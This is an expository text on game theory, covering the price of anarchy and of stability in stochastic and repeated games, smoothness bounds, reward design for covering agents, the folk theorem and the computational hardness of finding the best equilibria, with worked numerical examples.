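The games with choices A and B satisfy the theorem's assumptions, since each agent's choice determines only its own location. In the 7/16 game, both stages are smooth with λ = μ = 1/2, which guarantees 1/3 of the optimum, less than the actual 7/16. In the game with the payoff of 100, checking the stages for smoothness reveals the risk of a poor equilibrium, while checking their price of anarchy does not. When both agents are at X in the second stage, each would get 2 by moving to Y alone. These payoffs total 4, while the optimal total is 200 and the current total is 0, so λ can be at most 0.02. The stage has a perfect price of anarchy,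 but the smoothness condition also applies to outcomes that are not equilibria of the stage, and the whole game leads the agents to one of those.

The optimum in the theorem is the best that the agents could achieve while seeing only their own states. Drones that could radio their positions to one another might do better, and the theorem does not bound how far an equilibrium falls short of that. Zhang and colleagues leave wider classes of strategies and coarse correlated equilibria to future work. Coarse correlated equilibria look easier to cover, because the proof, like the one for one-shot games, considers only switches to a fixed plan.

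### Paying agents to cover a map

The theorem's main example is a covering game. Agents move around a grid in which some cells contain treasure, and each agent covers the cells near it. Welfare at each stage is the total value of the covered cells. The designer decides how to reward the agents, and Zhang and colleagues compare three ways:

- Every agent gets the full value of everything the group covers (a shared reward).
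- Each agent gets its marginal contribution, the value of the cells that it alone covers.
- The agents that cover a cell each get a fraction f(k) of its value, where k is the number of agents covering it.

The shared reward and the marginal contribution produce the same equilibria because they differ only by the value of what the other agents would cover without agent i, which agent i can't influence. Both guarantee at least half of the optimal welfare.

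With the sharing rule, the guarantee is 1/(1 + μ), where μ is the largest value that k·f(k) − f(k + 1) takes for any number of agents k. The reason is visible in a single cell. Suppose k agents cover it now and the optimum would have it covered too. The agents there currently receive k·f(k) of its value between them, and an agent that moved there alone would receive f(k + 1). The smoothness inequality limits the difference between the two. Choosing f to make μ as small as possible gives μ = 1/(e − 1), or about 0.58, and a guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or 63%. For comparison, the same formula also covers equal shares:

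| Rule | One agent gets | Two agents get, each | Three agents get, each | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Equal shares | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 50% |
| Tuned shares | 1 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 63% |

Two examples with stationary sites show why the best rule lies between the others. In the earlier game, sites A and B are worth 1 each, and one agent can cover either site while the other can cover only A. Under marginal contribution, the flexible agent can stay at A and leave B uncovered. Under tuned shares, the other agent joins it at A because doing so pays 0.42. The flexible agent's payoff at A then also drops to 0.42, so it moves to B, and the agents cover both sites.

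Equal shares would also solve this problem, but they reward crowding too much. If one site is worth 2 and another 0.9, two agents at the better site get 1 each and neither leaves. With tuned shares they get 0.84 each, so one moves to the second site. The tuned rule distributes less than a crowded site's full value, so it suits a designer who can withhold part of the reward but not agents who have to divide everything they find.

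Zhang and colleagues simulated three agents for ten steps on a 7 × 7 grid with nine treasures in three of the corners. All three rules led to total welfare of about 50, compared with an optimum of about 70. This is about 71% of the optimum, which is above both guarantees, but the rule with the better guarantee did not perform visibly better.

Agents in such a game can find an equilibrium by learning separately, because the covering game is a Markov potential game, which has a single function, called the potential, for all agents. Whenever one agent changes its strategy, its long-run payoff and the long-run total of the potential change by the same amount. (The score in the cost-sharing proof is a potential for a one-shot game.) An agent that improves its payoff therefore raises the potential's total, so if agents make such improvements one at a time, they can't return to an earlier combination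 of strategies. With the shared reward, the potential is welfare.

A potential ensures that learning converges, but not that the result is good. The prisoner's dilemma, for example, has a potential that is highest when both players defect. The convergence guarantee can also be quantitatively very weak. The proof by Zhang and colleagues assumes that every state has at least probability c of being visited at every step, and the number of samples it requires grows like 1/c⁶. For the simulated grid, they give c as about 3 in 10 billion. The simulation converged anyway, after a preliminary set of 50,000 episodes and 40 rounds of 800 episodes each.

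### When everyone shares one state

When boats share a fish stock, the stock is a state that they all affect. If one boat holds back, the stock grows and the other boats catch more. Optimal play and equilibrium play therefore lead to different states, and their histories can no longer be combined. As the game of Rich and Poor shows, a welfare guarantee that holds in each state may then fail for the whole game. In Rich, the agents play the prisoner's dilemma, for which λ = 10 and μ = 20 satisfy the smoothness inequality and guarantee 10/21, or 48%, of the optimal welfare. Larger constants in the same proportion bring the guarantee arbitrarily close to 50%. In Poor, all payoffs are 0, so no welfare can be lost. Yet the equilibrium in which both agents always defect achieves only 21% of the optimal welfare when play starts in Rich and the discount factor is 0.8.

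One can avoid the problem by defining smoothness on long-run values from the start. Zhang and colleagues credit this approach to Radanovic and others (2019) and to Chen, Zhang and Doan (2022), in *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*. In the version of Chen and colleagues, a stochastic game is (α, β)-smooth if, for every starting state s and every two joint strategies π and π′,

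Σ Vᵢ(s; π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ αV(s; π′) − βV(s; π).

Here Vᵢ is agent i's expected discounted total and V is the sum over all agents. The bound α/(1 + β) follows as in one-shot games, with long-run values in place of payoffs, and does not require independence. In Rich and Poor, an agent that always cooperates with a partner who always defects gets 0 at every stage. If π is mutual defection and π′ is mutual cooperation, the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 20α − 4.29β, so no choice of α and β gives a bound above 21%.

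This definition is hard to use because checking it takes so much computation. Two agents with two actions in each of 20 states have 2⁴⁰ joint strategies, or about a trillion, not counting those that randomise. The inequality must hold for every pair of joint strategies, and each value in it is the solution of a system of equations. With enough computation to check all of this, one could probably calculate the equilibria directly.

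Chen and colleagues therefore look for separate conditions on payoffs and transitions that together imply smoothness. The payoff condition is that, in each state, the agents' payoffs from switching alone to π′, summed over agents, are at least λ times the total payoff under π′ and at most μ times the total payoff under π. The transition condition applies to the discounted number of visits to each state. After any one agent switches, this number must be at least κ times its value under π′ minus ν times its value under π. If payoffs are never negative, the two conditions imply smoothness with α = κλ and β = μν.

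Rich and Poor fails both conditions. If both agents defect and each considers cooperating alone, the payoffs from switching add up to 0, while mutual cooperation gives 4, so λ must be 0. For the transitions, suppose both agents cooperate, and let π′ be the plan in which only Column defects. Row already cooperates, as π′ requires, so its switch never leads to Poor. The full plan does lead there, so κ must be 0. The transition condition covers every pair of strategies and every state, so it fails here because of a state that nobody wants to reach. The bound requires the long-run inequality only when π′ is the social optimum, so a weaker pair of conditions might be enough.

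For games that are both smooth and have a potential, Chen and colleagues also bound welfare while agents are still adjusting. They assume that the agent with the most to gain always moves next and switches to roughly its best reply, and that the potential is positive and never exceeds total welfare. Under these assumptions, all but a limited number of the joint strategies along the way come close to the guarantee, and how close depends on how many exceptions one accepts.

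When no useful bound is available, researchers can estimate the loss of social welfare by training agents. Parikh, Nigam and colleagues do this in *Context-Aware Inefficiency of Self-Interested Agents in UAV Wildfire Fighting*, which calculates a separate price of anarchy for each starting state in a simulated forest of 15 × 15 trees with two firefighting drones. Each drone loses 0.5 points for every tree that catches fire in its own region and 0.1 for every tree that does so elsewhere, while the social objective subtracts 0.5 for every tree that catches fire in either region. They trained one pair of drones on the selfish rewards and another on the social objective, then compared the two pairs for each place where a fire could start.

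The loss varied with the location of the fire. In a scenario where both home regions lay on the same side of the map, it was high for fires that began between them. An average over all starting points would hide this variation, and an agency that knew where the loss was likely to be large could send help or take over there. The estimates depend on the training, however. Parikh and colleagues treat them as lower bounds on the true inefficiency, because selfish training finds some equilibrium, not necessarily the worst one. That is right if selfish training reaches an equilibrium, which is not certain. Each estimate also comes from a single trained pair of each kind.

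### Losses without a limit

The price of anarchy is unbounded in some stochastic games. *Equilibria in Quantitative Concurrent Games* (Almagor, Alur and Bansal, 2018) studies games in which each agent tries to reach a target state at minimum cost. Its example can be read as two trucks driving to a depot.

The two drivers can take a shortcut only if both ask for it. At the end of the shortcut, each driver picks the left or right lane. The first driver pays a fee of 1 if the lanes match, and the second pays it if they differ. If either driver doesn't ask for the shortcut, both take a detour, which costs each of them W. The detour ends at a gate that opens only if both drivers push it at the same time. Each failed attempt costs each driver another W.

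The social optimum is the shortcut, at a total cost of 1. But if drivers aren't allowed to randomise, the shortcut can't be part of an equilibrium, because whoever is about to pay the fee would change lanes. In the best equilibrium, both drivers refuse the shortcut and push the gate at the first attempt. Neither can change the route alone, and the total cost is 2W, so the price of stability is also 2W. Even a very large W takes few digits to write, so this ratio can grow exponentially with the length of the game's description, but Almagor and colleagues show that it can't grow faster.

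In the worst equilibrium, neither driver ever pushes the gate, since neither can open it by pushing alone. Both wait forever, so the equilibrium's cost and the price of anarchy are infinite.

The price of stability falls to 1 if the drivers may toss coins for their lanes, because each then has an expected cost of 1/2 on the shortcut and nobody gains by refusing it. A large price of stability also doesn't require several stages, since a prisoner's dilemma with large enough numbers has one too. The infinite price of anarchy remains even if the drivers randomise, and it can't occur in a one-shot game with a positive optimum and finite costs. But it comes from miscoordination that is fragile. Pushing the gate adds nothing to a driver's cost, so a driver who sees even a slight chance that the other will push should push too.

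Conflict can produce almost as large a loss, and a sturdier one. In Rich and Poor, let the chance of recovering from Poor at each stage vary. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium throughout, and an agent that cooperates alone in Rich loses a full point. The share of the optimal welfare that this equilibrium keeps, starting from Rich, is:

| Chance of recovery per stage | Discount factor 0.8 | Discount factor 0.99 |
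|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 21% | 17% |
| 1/10 | 13% | 5% |
| 1/100 | 10% | 1% |

With a discount factor of 0.8, the share never falls below 10%, because the first stage alone gives each agent 1 out of a possible total of 10. If agents are more patient and recovery is slower, the share can fall arbitrarily close to zero, while the price of anarchy of the stage game in Rich stays at 1/2.

### A pollution stock with a simple price

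Exact formulas for the price of anarchy are possible when the game depends on the state in a simple enough way. *Price of anarchy in a linear-state stochastic dynamic game* (Parilina, Sedakov and Zaccour, 2017) derives one for games in which payoffs and the next state change in proportion to the current state. Chance events branch from one period to the next, and the players can't influence them. An earlier version, *Price of anarchy in a dynamic game of environmental management* (2016), applies the formula both to countries that affect one another only through pollution and to countries whose decisions also interact economically.

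A simplified case without chance events shows why such games are easy to solve. If damage is proportional to the pollution stock, an extra tonne does the same harm however much pollution is already there. Let c be the discounted harm that one tonne does to each country over all future seasons. Two countries each get a benefit of 10E − E²/2 from emitting E tonnes. A selfish country emits until its marginal benefit, 10 − E, equals the harm to itself, so E = 10 − c. If the countries plan jointly, they count the harm to both, so E = 10 − 2c. Neither amount depends on the stock, so neither country has to predict how the other will react to changes in it, unlike in Dockner and Long's model.

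| Harm per tonne, c | Payoff per country, selfish | Payoff per country, joint planning | Welfare gap per country | Joint payoff divided by selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.5 | 32 | 0.5 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 8 | 4.5 | 2.29 |
| 4 | −6 | 2 | 8 | −0.33 |

Each payoff covers one season of emissions and all the later damage they cause. The welfare gap is c²/2. As usual, the ratio depends on where zero payoff is set, and it is meaningless when the selfish payoff is negative.

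Parilina and colleagues define a price of anarchy for each player, as the player's outcome under cooperation divided by its outcome without cooperation. This ratio can be below 1, because joint planning maximises the total and may leave some players worse off. Suppose c is 3 for one country and the other suffers no damage. Without cooperation, the second country emits 10 and gets 50. Under the joint plan, it emits 7 and gets 45.5, so it would need compensation to agree.

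*Prices of Anarchy, Information, and Cooperation in Differential Games* (Başar and Zhu, 2011) extends the price of anarchy to games in continuous time and derives explicit bounds for large populations of players.

### Moving in turn

Letting agents act one after another turns a one-shot game into a stochastic game whose state is the list of choices so far. This can remove bad equilibria. Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos, in *The Curse of Simultaneity*, measure the effect with the sequential price of anarchy. They assume that each agent sees the earlier choices and correctly foresees the later ones. The agents play a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that their strategies form an equilibrium from every point that play could reach, including points it never reaches.

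Suppose three firms share the cost of a server, and they can use one that costs 1.2 or one that costs 3. If they choose at the same time, all three may end up on the expensive server, where each pays 1, since a firm that left alone would pay 1.2. Now let them choose in turn, and work backwards:

- The third firm joins the cheap server if at least one firm is already there, because it then pays at most 0.6.
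- The second firm knows this. Even if the first firm chose the expensive server, the second does better on the cheap one, where the third will join it and each will pay 0.6 instead of 1.
- The first firm can therefore count on both of the others and chooses the cheap server. All three pay 0.4.

The general proof is similar. It starts with the facility that has the lowest cost per user when everyone who can use it does. No agent can pay less than this, so the last of its potential users to move joins if the others have, the second-to-last joins because it foresees this, and so on back to the first. The argument then repeats with the remaining agents. Computer scientists already knew that choosing facilities this way gives a total cost of at most about Hₙ (the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) times the optimum, which is also the bound on the price of stability. For a thousand agents, the worst case falls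 from 1,000 times the optimum to about 7.5 times, whatever order they move in.

Moving in turn doesn't help in the earlier game where private alternatives draw agents away from a shared facility one by one, because that game's only equilibrium is the bad one. It doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma either, because the second agent defects whatever the first one did. It can help in a stag hunt, because the first hunter can show the second what it has chosen.

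Moving in turn also lowers the price of anarchy in other games. In the job-scheduling games that Chung and colleagues studied, the ordinary price of anarchy has no limit. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that with n jobs and m machines, the sequential version is at most on the order of m × 2ⁿ, and that it reaches n in some games. In consensus games, each agent joins one of two parties and incurs a penalty for every contact in the other party. Equilibria can be arbitrarily bad when all agents choose at once, but agents who choose in turn always reach the optimum if there are no ties.

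These results depend on agents looking far ahead. Suppose each of n agents can pay 1 for a private facility or share one that costs 1.2. If agents arrive in turn and consider only the present cost, they will all choose private facilities, at a total cost of n, because each arrives to find nobody to share with. Looking far ahead may also be too hard computationally. For job scheduling and for congestion games in general, finding the subgame perfect equilibrium is PSPACE-complete, so a fast method that works for every such game is unlikely to exist.

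Moving in turn can also lower welfare, because the first agent can use its position to gain at the other's expense. Suppose two firms have no production costs and sell at a price of 1 minus their total output. If they choose output at the same time, each produces 1/3 and together they earn 0.222, or 89% of the maximum joint profit. If one firm moves first, it produces 1/2, the other produces only 1/4, and their joint profit falls to 0.188, or 75% of the maximum. Customers then pay 1/4 instead of 1/3, so if social welfare includes the customers, moving in turn raises it.

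## Strategies that remember the past: the folk theorem

When agents move in turn, later agents can react to earlier choices. Agents that play the same game repeatedly can react to everything that has happened so far, so each can make its future behaviour depend on how the others treat it now. Repetition can make cooperation an equilibrium even in the prisoner's dilemma, but it also creates many other equilibria, some with very low social welfare.

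### The threat of permanent defection

Suppose two agents repeat the prisoner's dilemma with discount factor γ. As before, mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Both agents use a strategy called grim trigger, in which they cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever.

An agent that keeps cooperating gets 2 in every round, for a total of 2/(1 − γ). An agent that defects gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good if

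2/(1 − γ) ≥ 3 + γ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2γ, so γ must be at least 1/2. With γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 3.33 and defecting 3.67. With γ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 4.5. The agents have reason to carry out the threat, because an agent that expects the other to defect forever does best by defecting too.

When γ is below 1/2, cleverer strategies don't help. An agent that cooperates gives up 1 point so that the other gains 2, and 2 points in the next round are worth less to it than 1 point now. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) describes a version of the dilemma with the same threshold. Below it, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round, while at exactly 1/2 there are many others.

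The threshold also depends on how harsh the punishment is. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when one agent defects alone. Grim trigger again sustains cooperation when γ is at least 1/2. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other agent's last move, is more forgiving and needs γ to be at least 2/3. Below that, an agent does better by alternating between defection and cooperation than by cooperating steadily. At γ = 0.6, for example, alternating is worth 7.81 and steady cooperation 7.5. If agents defect at γ = 0.4 and cooperate at γ = 0.6, the difference may therefore reflect grim trigger's threshold rather than the learning algorithm.

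### What the folk theorem covers

Grim trigger is one case of a general result called the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. The theorem concerns average payoffs, which are discounted totals multiplied by 1 − γ, so a player who gets 2 points in every round has an average payoff of 2.

A combination of payoffs is feasible if the agents can produce it by mixing outcomes. For example, if both cooperate half the time and Row alone defects the other half, Row averages 2.5 and Column averages 1.

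An agent's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it plays its best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, because an agent can always defect. No equilibrium gives an agent less than its minimax payoff, since it could secure that much by itself.

Fudenberg and Maskin proved that two players can get any feasible combination of average payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium of the repeated game, as long as both get more than their minimax payoffs and the discount factor is close enough to 1. Subgame perfection ensures that the players would also carry out the punishments. The theorem assumes that the players see each other's past actions and a shared random draw, such as a public coin toss. Without the shared draw, they can still get as close to these payoffs as they like.

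Patience matters because the gain from cheating comes once, while the punishment is spread over many rounds. Suppose an agent is meant to average v, could get at most b in a single round by cheating, and would then receive its minimax payoff m forever. Cheating yields an average of at most (1 − γ)b + γm, so the agent will not cheat if

γ ≥ (b − v)/(b − m).

For mutual cooperation this is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 1/2. For an agreement that gives an agent only 1.1 per round, it is 0.95. Patient agents can therefore be stuck in very lopsided agreements, because even a bad deal is better than permanent punishment.

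### When actions also change the state

Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, extended the result to stochastic games in which agents see one another's actions. In such a game, a deviation can both earn a quick gain and move everyone to another state, with different feasible payoffs and punishments. The extension works when these differences fade as the agents become more patient, so that the starting state has almost no effect on long-run average payoffs.

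A condition called irreducibility ensures this. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, define it to mean that from any state, the other players can give the game a chance of eventually reaching any other state, whatever one player does. No single agent can then trap the others in a state for good. Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2009), in *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games*, point out that a weaker condition is enough, namely that there is one state the game can reach from every other state, whatever strategies the players use.

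The game of Rich and Poor satisfies the condition, because either agent can move the game to Poor by defecting, and the game always has an even chance of leaving Poor. With Markov strategies, cooperation is an equilibrium only if γ is at least 0.4. If the agents also threaten to defect forever after any defection, the threshold drops to about 0.35. Memory lowers the threshold only a little because the move to Poor already punishes a defector.

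Remembering the past can't help sustain cooperation when a deviation leaves the other players unable to punish the deviator. Suppose two firms share a market. Each year that neither attacks, each earns 2. A firm that attacks alone earns 3 that year and 2.5 in every later year, while its rival goes out of business and earns nothing from then on. If both attack, each earns 1 that year and a coin toss decides which of them owns the market afterwards.

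With γ = 0.9, holding back forever is worth 20 to each firm, while a lone attack is worth 3 + 9 × 2.5 = 25.5 to the attacker. The victim can't retaliate because it no longer has a business. More patience makes the problem worse, since with γ = 0.99 the figures are 200 and 250.5. To hold back, each firm would have to expect more than 2.5 a year on average, but the two together can never earn more than 4 a year. In the only equilibrium, both therefore attack immediately, which is worth 12.25 to each when γ is 0.9.

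Now suppose the loser has a 10% chance of re-entering the market each year. The attacker can then expect eventual retaliation, and holding back becomes an equilibrium once γ reaches about 0.9.

Irreversible states do not always make cooperation harder. If the move to Poor were permanent, a defector in Rich would get 3 and then nothing, and cooperation would be an equilibrium for any γ of at least 1/3. Cooperation depends on whether the permanent state hurts the agent that caused it. Fudenberg and Yamamoto also note that any one-shot game can be the first round of a stochastic game that then moves to a permanent state. If nothing the agents do matters in that state, they will play the first round as a one-shot game, however patient they are.

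### Where the premises can fail

**Observability.** Punishment is less useful when agents sometimes see defections that did not happen. Suppose two agents use grim trigger, and each round of cooperation carries a 5% risk that both mistakenly see a defection. With γ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 16.9 to each instead of 20. With γ = 0.99, it is worth 117 instead of 200. Patient agents lose a larger share because they give more weight to later rounds, when a false alarm is more likely to have already ended cooperation for good.

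The folk theorem can survive such noise if punishments shift payoffs from one agent to another instead of destroying them. When the signals implicate one agent, that agent does worse in future and the others do better, so a mistaken punishment redistributes payoffs but lowers their total only a little. This requires signals that help to show who deviated as well as that someone did. Fudenberg and Yamamoto proved a folk theorem for irreducible stochastic games under such conditions. With two agents who each have two actions, three public signals are usually enough, provided that neither agent can rule out the relevant change of state. In their proof, the agents use Markov strategies until the state returns to where it started, and the signals seen in the meantime determine each agent's payoffs from then on.

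Hörner and colleagues independently reached a similar result under weaker conditions, because their players can also infer past actions from the state itself. In one of their examples, two players alternate being in charge, switching at random intervals. The one in charge can either give both players 1 or make a gift, taking 0 and giving the other player 3. If both always make the gift and spend equal time in charge, each averages 1.5. The only signal the players see is who is in charge next. If making the gift changes the odds of staying in charge, the record of who was in charge provides evidence of past gifts, and patient players can sustain them. If the gift doesn't affect these odds, the players have no public evidence of a refusal, and each gets 1 in any equilibrium based on public information.

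Agents may not see the state. *Stochastic games with hidden states* (Yamamoto, 2019) proves a folk theorem for players who receive only noisy public information about it. The theorem assumes that, when players are patient, their initial beliefs about the state do not affect which payoffs are feasible and above the minimax level.

**Patience.** The discount factor includes the chance that there is another round, so agents that care about the future may still act impatiently if the game could end soon. If the agents know which round is last, both defect in it whatever happened before, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin show that if each agent might, with some small probability, be a type that always cooperates until somebody defects, even purely selfish agents cooperate until shortly before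 the end of a long enough game. But the outcome is no easier to predict, because in two-player games other assumptions about the unusual type can produce practically any payoffs that the infinite game allows.

Acting often is also different from being patient. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, consider firms that can adjust their research spending every day, although breakthroughs are rare. Shorter rounds bring the discount factor per round close to 1 but don't shorten the wait for the next breakthrough. A firm that starts in a strong position may keep that position for most of the future it cares about, so the possible equilibrium payoffs usually still depend on the starting state.

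**Stable partners.** Grim trigger relies on a defector meeting its victim again. Suppose each partnership ends with probability b after every round, and the agents then move to new partners who don't know their past. A defector gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in each later round with the same partner, so cooperation now requires γ(1 − b) ≥ 1/2. With γ = 0.9, cooperation fails if more than 44% of partnerships end each round. Sharing records of past behaviour would solve this problem, at least if agents can't escape their records by changing identity.

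Some participants play only once, so threats about the future have no effect on them. Hörner and colleagues describe two political parties that alternate in power and households that decide whether to produce. The ruling party can either collect a fixed tax or confiscate everything. Each household considers only the present, so it produces only if confiscation is unlikely enough. The households can't observe confiscation directly, but a party that confiscates is more likely to lose power. If confiscation increases that likelihood too little, even very patient parties can't sustain production, and both end up with nothing.

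**Credible punishment.** In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is itself an equilibrium, so agents need no extra incentive to use it as a punishment. In other games, punishing can hurt the punisher more than the culprit. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, the punisher gets −2 in each round of punishment and the culprit gets 0. The punisher will only go through with this if threatened with a harsher punishment, whoever carries out that punishment must be threatened with an even harsher one, and so on. Discounting limits how harsh a punishment can be, because rounds in the distant future hardly count.

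With two players, both minimax each other for a fixed number of rounds after any deviation, then return to the agreed plan. A further deviation restarts the count, so the punishment ends soonest if both players complete it. With three or more players, mutual minimaxing may be impossible, so those who punish the deviator instead receive a slightly better payoff afterwards. For larger groups, Fudenberg and Maskin therefore also require that it be possible to reward the punishers without rewarding the deviator.

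They also give a game in which such rewards are impossible. Three players each pick one of two options, and all of them get 1 if all three picks match and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by picking different options. But because all three always get the same payoff, the two punishers also get 0, and any later reward for them goes to the third player too. As a result, no subgame perfect equilibrium gives the players less than 1/4, their expected payoff if each tosses a coin.

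**Renegotiation.** The prospect of renegotiation undermines grim trigger, as it does the threats in the pollution game. After a defection, the agents would get 1 point per round forever, but they could get 2 by agreeing to cooperate again.

A different punishment avoids this in the prisoner's dilemma. After Row defects, Row has to cooperate for one round while Column defects, and then both return to cooperation. If Row refuses, it faces the same punishment in the next round. Row gains 1 point from the original defection but loses 2 points a round later, so it has no net gain from defecting if γ is at least 1/2. If Row accepts the punishment, it gets 0 instead of 1 now but returns to cooperation one round sooner, which is worthwhile for the same values of γ. Column gets 3 during the punishment, more than it would get by forgiving Row, so it has no reason to renegotiate. The objection is therefore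 strongest where no punishment benefits the victim, as with pollution.

### Better best equilibria, and worse worst ones

Equilibria in Markov strategies remain equilibria when agents have memory, so memory can only add equilibria. It can therefore only raise the welfare of the best equilibrium and lower that of the worst, if it changes either. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ of at least 1/2, memory raises the price of stability from 1/2 to 1, while the price of anarchy remains 1/2.

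Even with very patient agents, the best equilibrium may fall short of the social optimum. If all of Row's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are ten times as large, welfare is highest, at 30, when Row always defects and Column always cooperates. But Column would then get 0, and it can secure 1 by defecting. The best outcome the agents can approach has both cooperating half the time and Row defecting alone the other half. On average, this gives Row 25 and Column 1, for a total of 26, or 87% of the optimum. To reach the optimum, Row would have to compensate Column with a side payment.

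The worst equilibrium can become much worse, even in a game that has no dilemma. Suppose two agents each choose whether to work or to sabotage the other:

| | Column works | Column sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **Row works** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Row sabotages** | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |

Each agent gets 1 point more by working, whatever the other agent does. In the one-shot game both agents work, which is the social optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1.

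Suppose the agents repeat the game with γ = 0.9 and both expect to follow this plan. They sabotage for ten rounds and then work forever, and if either departs from the plan, the ten rounds start again. The plan is worth 0.46 to each agent. An agent that works in the first round gets 0 instead of −1 but restarts the ten rounds, so its total is 0.9 × 0.46 = 0.41. Departing later is even less attractive, because the rounds in which both work are closer. The plan is therefore a subgame perfect equilibrium, and it gives each agent about 2% of the optimal 20. With γ = 0.99, the agents could sabotage each other for 109 rounds, and the share would fall below 0.2%.

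Such a plan is as much an equilibrium as steady work is, even though nobody would design it and nothing in the theory suggests that agents are likely to adopt it. This is a problem for anyone who uses equilibrium as a design goal. Garrido-Merchán argues that saying agents "reached an equilibrium" of the repeated prisoner's dilemma conveys almost nothing, because for patient agents the folk theorem allows nearly every payoff above the minimax level. Designers usually want welfare, fairness or robustness, and he recommends that they explicitly choose one of these and measure it.

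This argument applies to agents that have memory and are patient enough. With γ below 1/2, the repeated dilemma in the first table has only one equilibrium, so knowing that the agents are in equilibrium is enough to identify the outcome, which is the poor one. The designer partly controls which case applies. As Garrido-Merchán points out, a single bit of memory is enough for a trained policy to sustain cooperation. A measured rate of cooperation therefore reflects the memory, the discount factor and any shared source of randomness at least as much as the learning algorithm. The same is true of experiments that repeat a game with language models. Giving agents memory makes good outcomes possible, but the designer still has to find one, which can take a great deal of computation, and get the agents to expect it.

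## Finding the equilibrium with the highest welfare

If a designer wants agents to play a good equilibrium, that equilibrium has to exist, somebody has to be able to compute it, and agents that learn on their own have to end up in it. The first two conditions don't guarantee the third. The good equilibrium of the stag hunt is easy to see from the payoff table, but when Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, ran four standard learning algorithms on a version of the game, all four settled on the worse equilibrium.

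### Why the best Nash equilibrium is hard to compute

In a small one-shot game, finding the best pure equilibrium is easy. With two agents and 100 actions each, a computer can check all 10,000 pairs of actions and pick the one with the highest welfare from those where neither agent gains by switching actions alone. Including equilibria in which agents randomise makes the problem hard.

*Nash and Correlated Equilibria* (Gilboa and Zemel, 1989) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has a Nash equilibrium that gives every player at least some required payoff. This means the problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002; journal version 2008) strengthened this result with a single construction that turns satisfiability, a standard hard problem,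 into a two-player game. A satisfiability problem has n variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x is true or y is false". The task is to decide whether some assignment of values to the variables makes every clause true.

In the game, each player makes a claim about one variable ("x is true"), challenges a variable, challenges a clause, or opts out. The payoffs are:

- Two claims pay 1 each, or −2 each if they contradict each other.
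- A challenge to a variable pays 2 against a claim about any other variable, but 2 − n against a claim about that one.
- A challenge to a clause pays 2 against a claim that does not make the clause true, but 2 − n against one that does.
- Opting out pays 1 if the other player stays in and 0 if both opt out.
- Everything else pays −2, including making a claim that the other player challenges.

If an assignment makes every clause true and each player picks one of its n claims at random, each gets a payoff of 1. A player who challenges a variable instead also averages (2 − n)/n + 2(n − 1)/n = 1, and one who challenges a clause averages at most 1, so neither gains by switching. If the assignment leaves a clause false, a player can always get 2 by challenging that clause, so picking the assignment's claims at random is not an equilibrium. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the only other equilibrium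 is for both players to opt out.

The best equilibrium therefore has a total welfare of 2 if the clauses can all be true together, and 0 if they can't. The social optimum is 2 in both cases, because two compatible claims always give each player 1, so deciding whether the price of stability is 1 or 0 is as hard as satisfiability. Finding an equilibrium with even 1% of the best equilibrium's welfare is no easier, because a method that always found one would also distinguish the two cases.

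These results concern the worst case, and many actual games may be easier. Even finding one Nash equilibrium, whatever its welfare, is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but no known method always finds one quickly.

### The best correlated equilibrium as a linear programme

In a small game, it is much easier to find the best correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately tells each agent its part. Two boats want the same fishing ground, and each can hold back or push in:

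| | Column holds back | Column pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Row pushes** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Let a be the probability that the mediator tells both to hold back, b that it tells only Column to push, c that it tells only Row to push, and d that it tells both to push. The best correlated equilibrium solves

maximise 8a + 6b + 6c + 0d

subject to

- 4a + 1b ≥ 5a + 0b (Row obeys when told to hold back)
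- 5c + 0d ≥ 4c + 1d (Row obeys when told to push)
- 4a + 1c ≥ 5a + 0c (Column obeys when told to hold back)
- 5b + 0d ≥ 4b + 1d (Column obeys when told to push)
- a + b + c + d = 1, with none of them negative.

The four obedience conditions simplify to b ≥ a, c ≥ d, c ≥ a and b ≥ d. Welfare is zero when both boats push in, so the best equilibrium sets d = 0. Welfare is then 6 + 2a, and a can be at most 1/3 because b and c must each be at least as large. The mediator therefore picks each of the three remaining outcomes with probability 1/3, which gives a welfare of 6.67. The best Nash equilibrium, in which one boat pushes in and the other holds back, has a welfare of 6, and the social optimum is 8.

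The objective and every condition are linear in the probabilities, so this is a linear programme, which standard software can solve even with many thousands of unknowns. A Nash equilibrium also requires the agents to draw their actions independently, so each probability must be a product, such as Row's chance of pushing times Column's. These products are not linear, and a blend of two Nash equilibria is usually not a Nash equilibrium.

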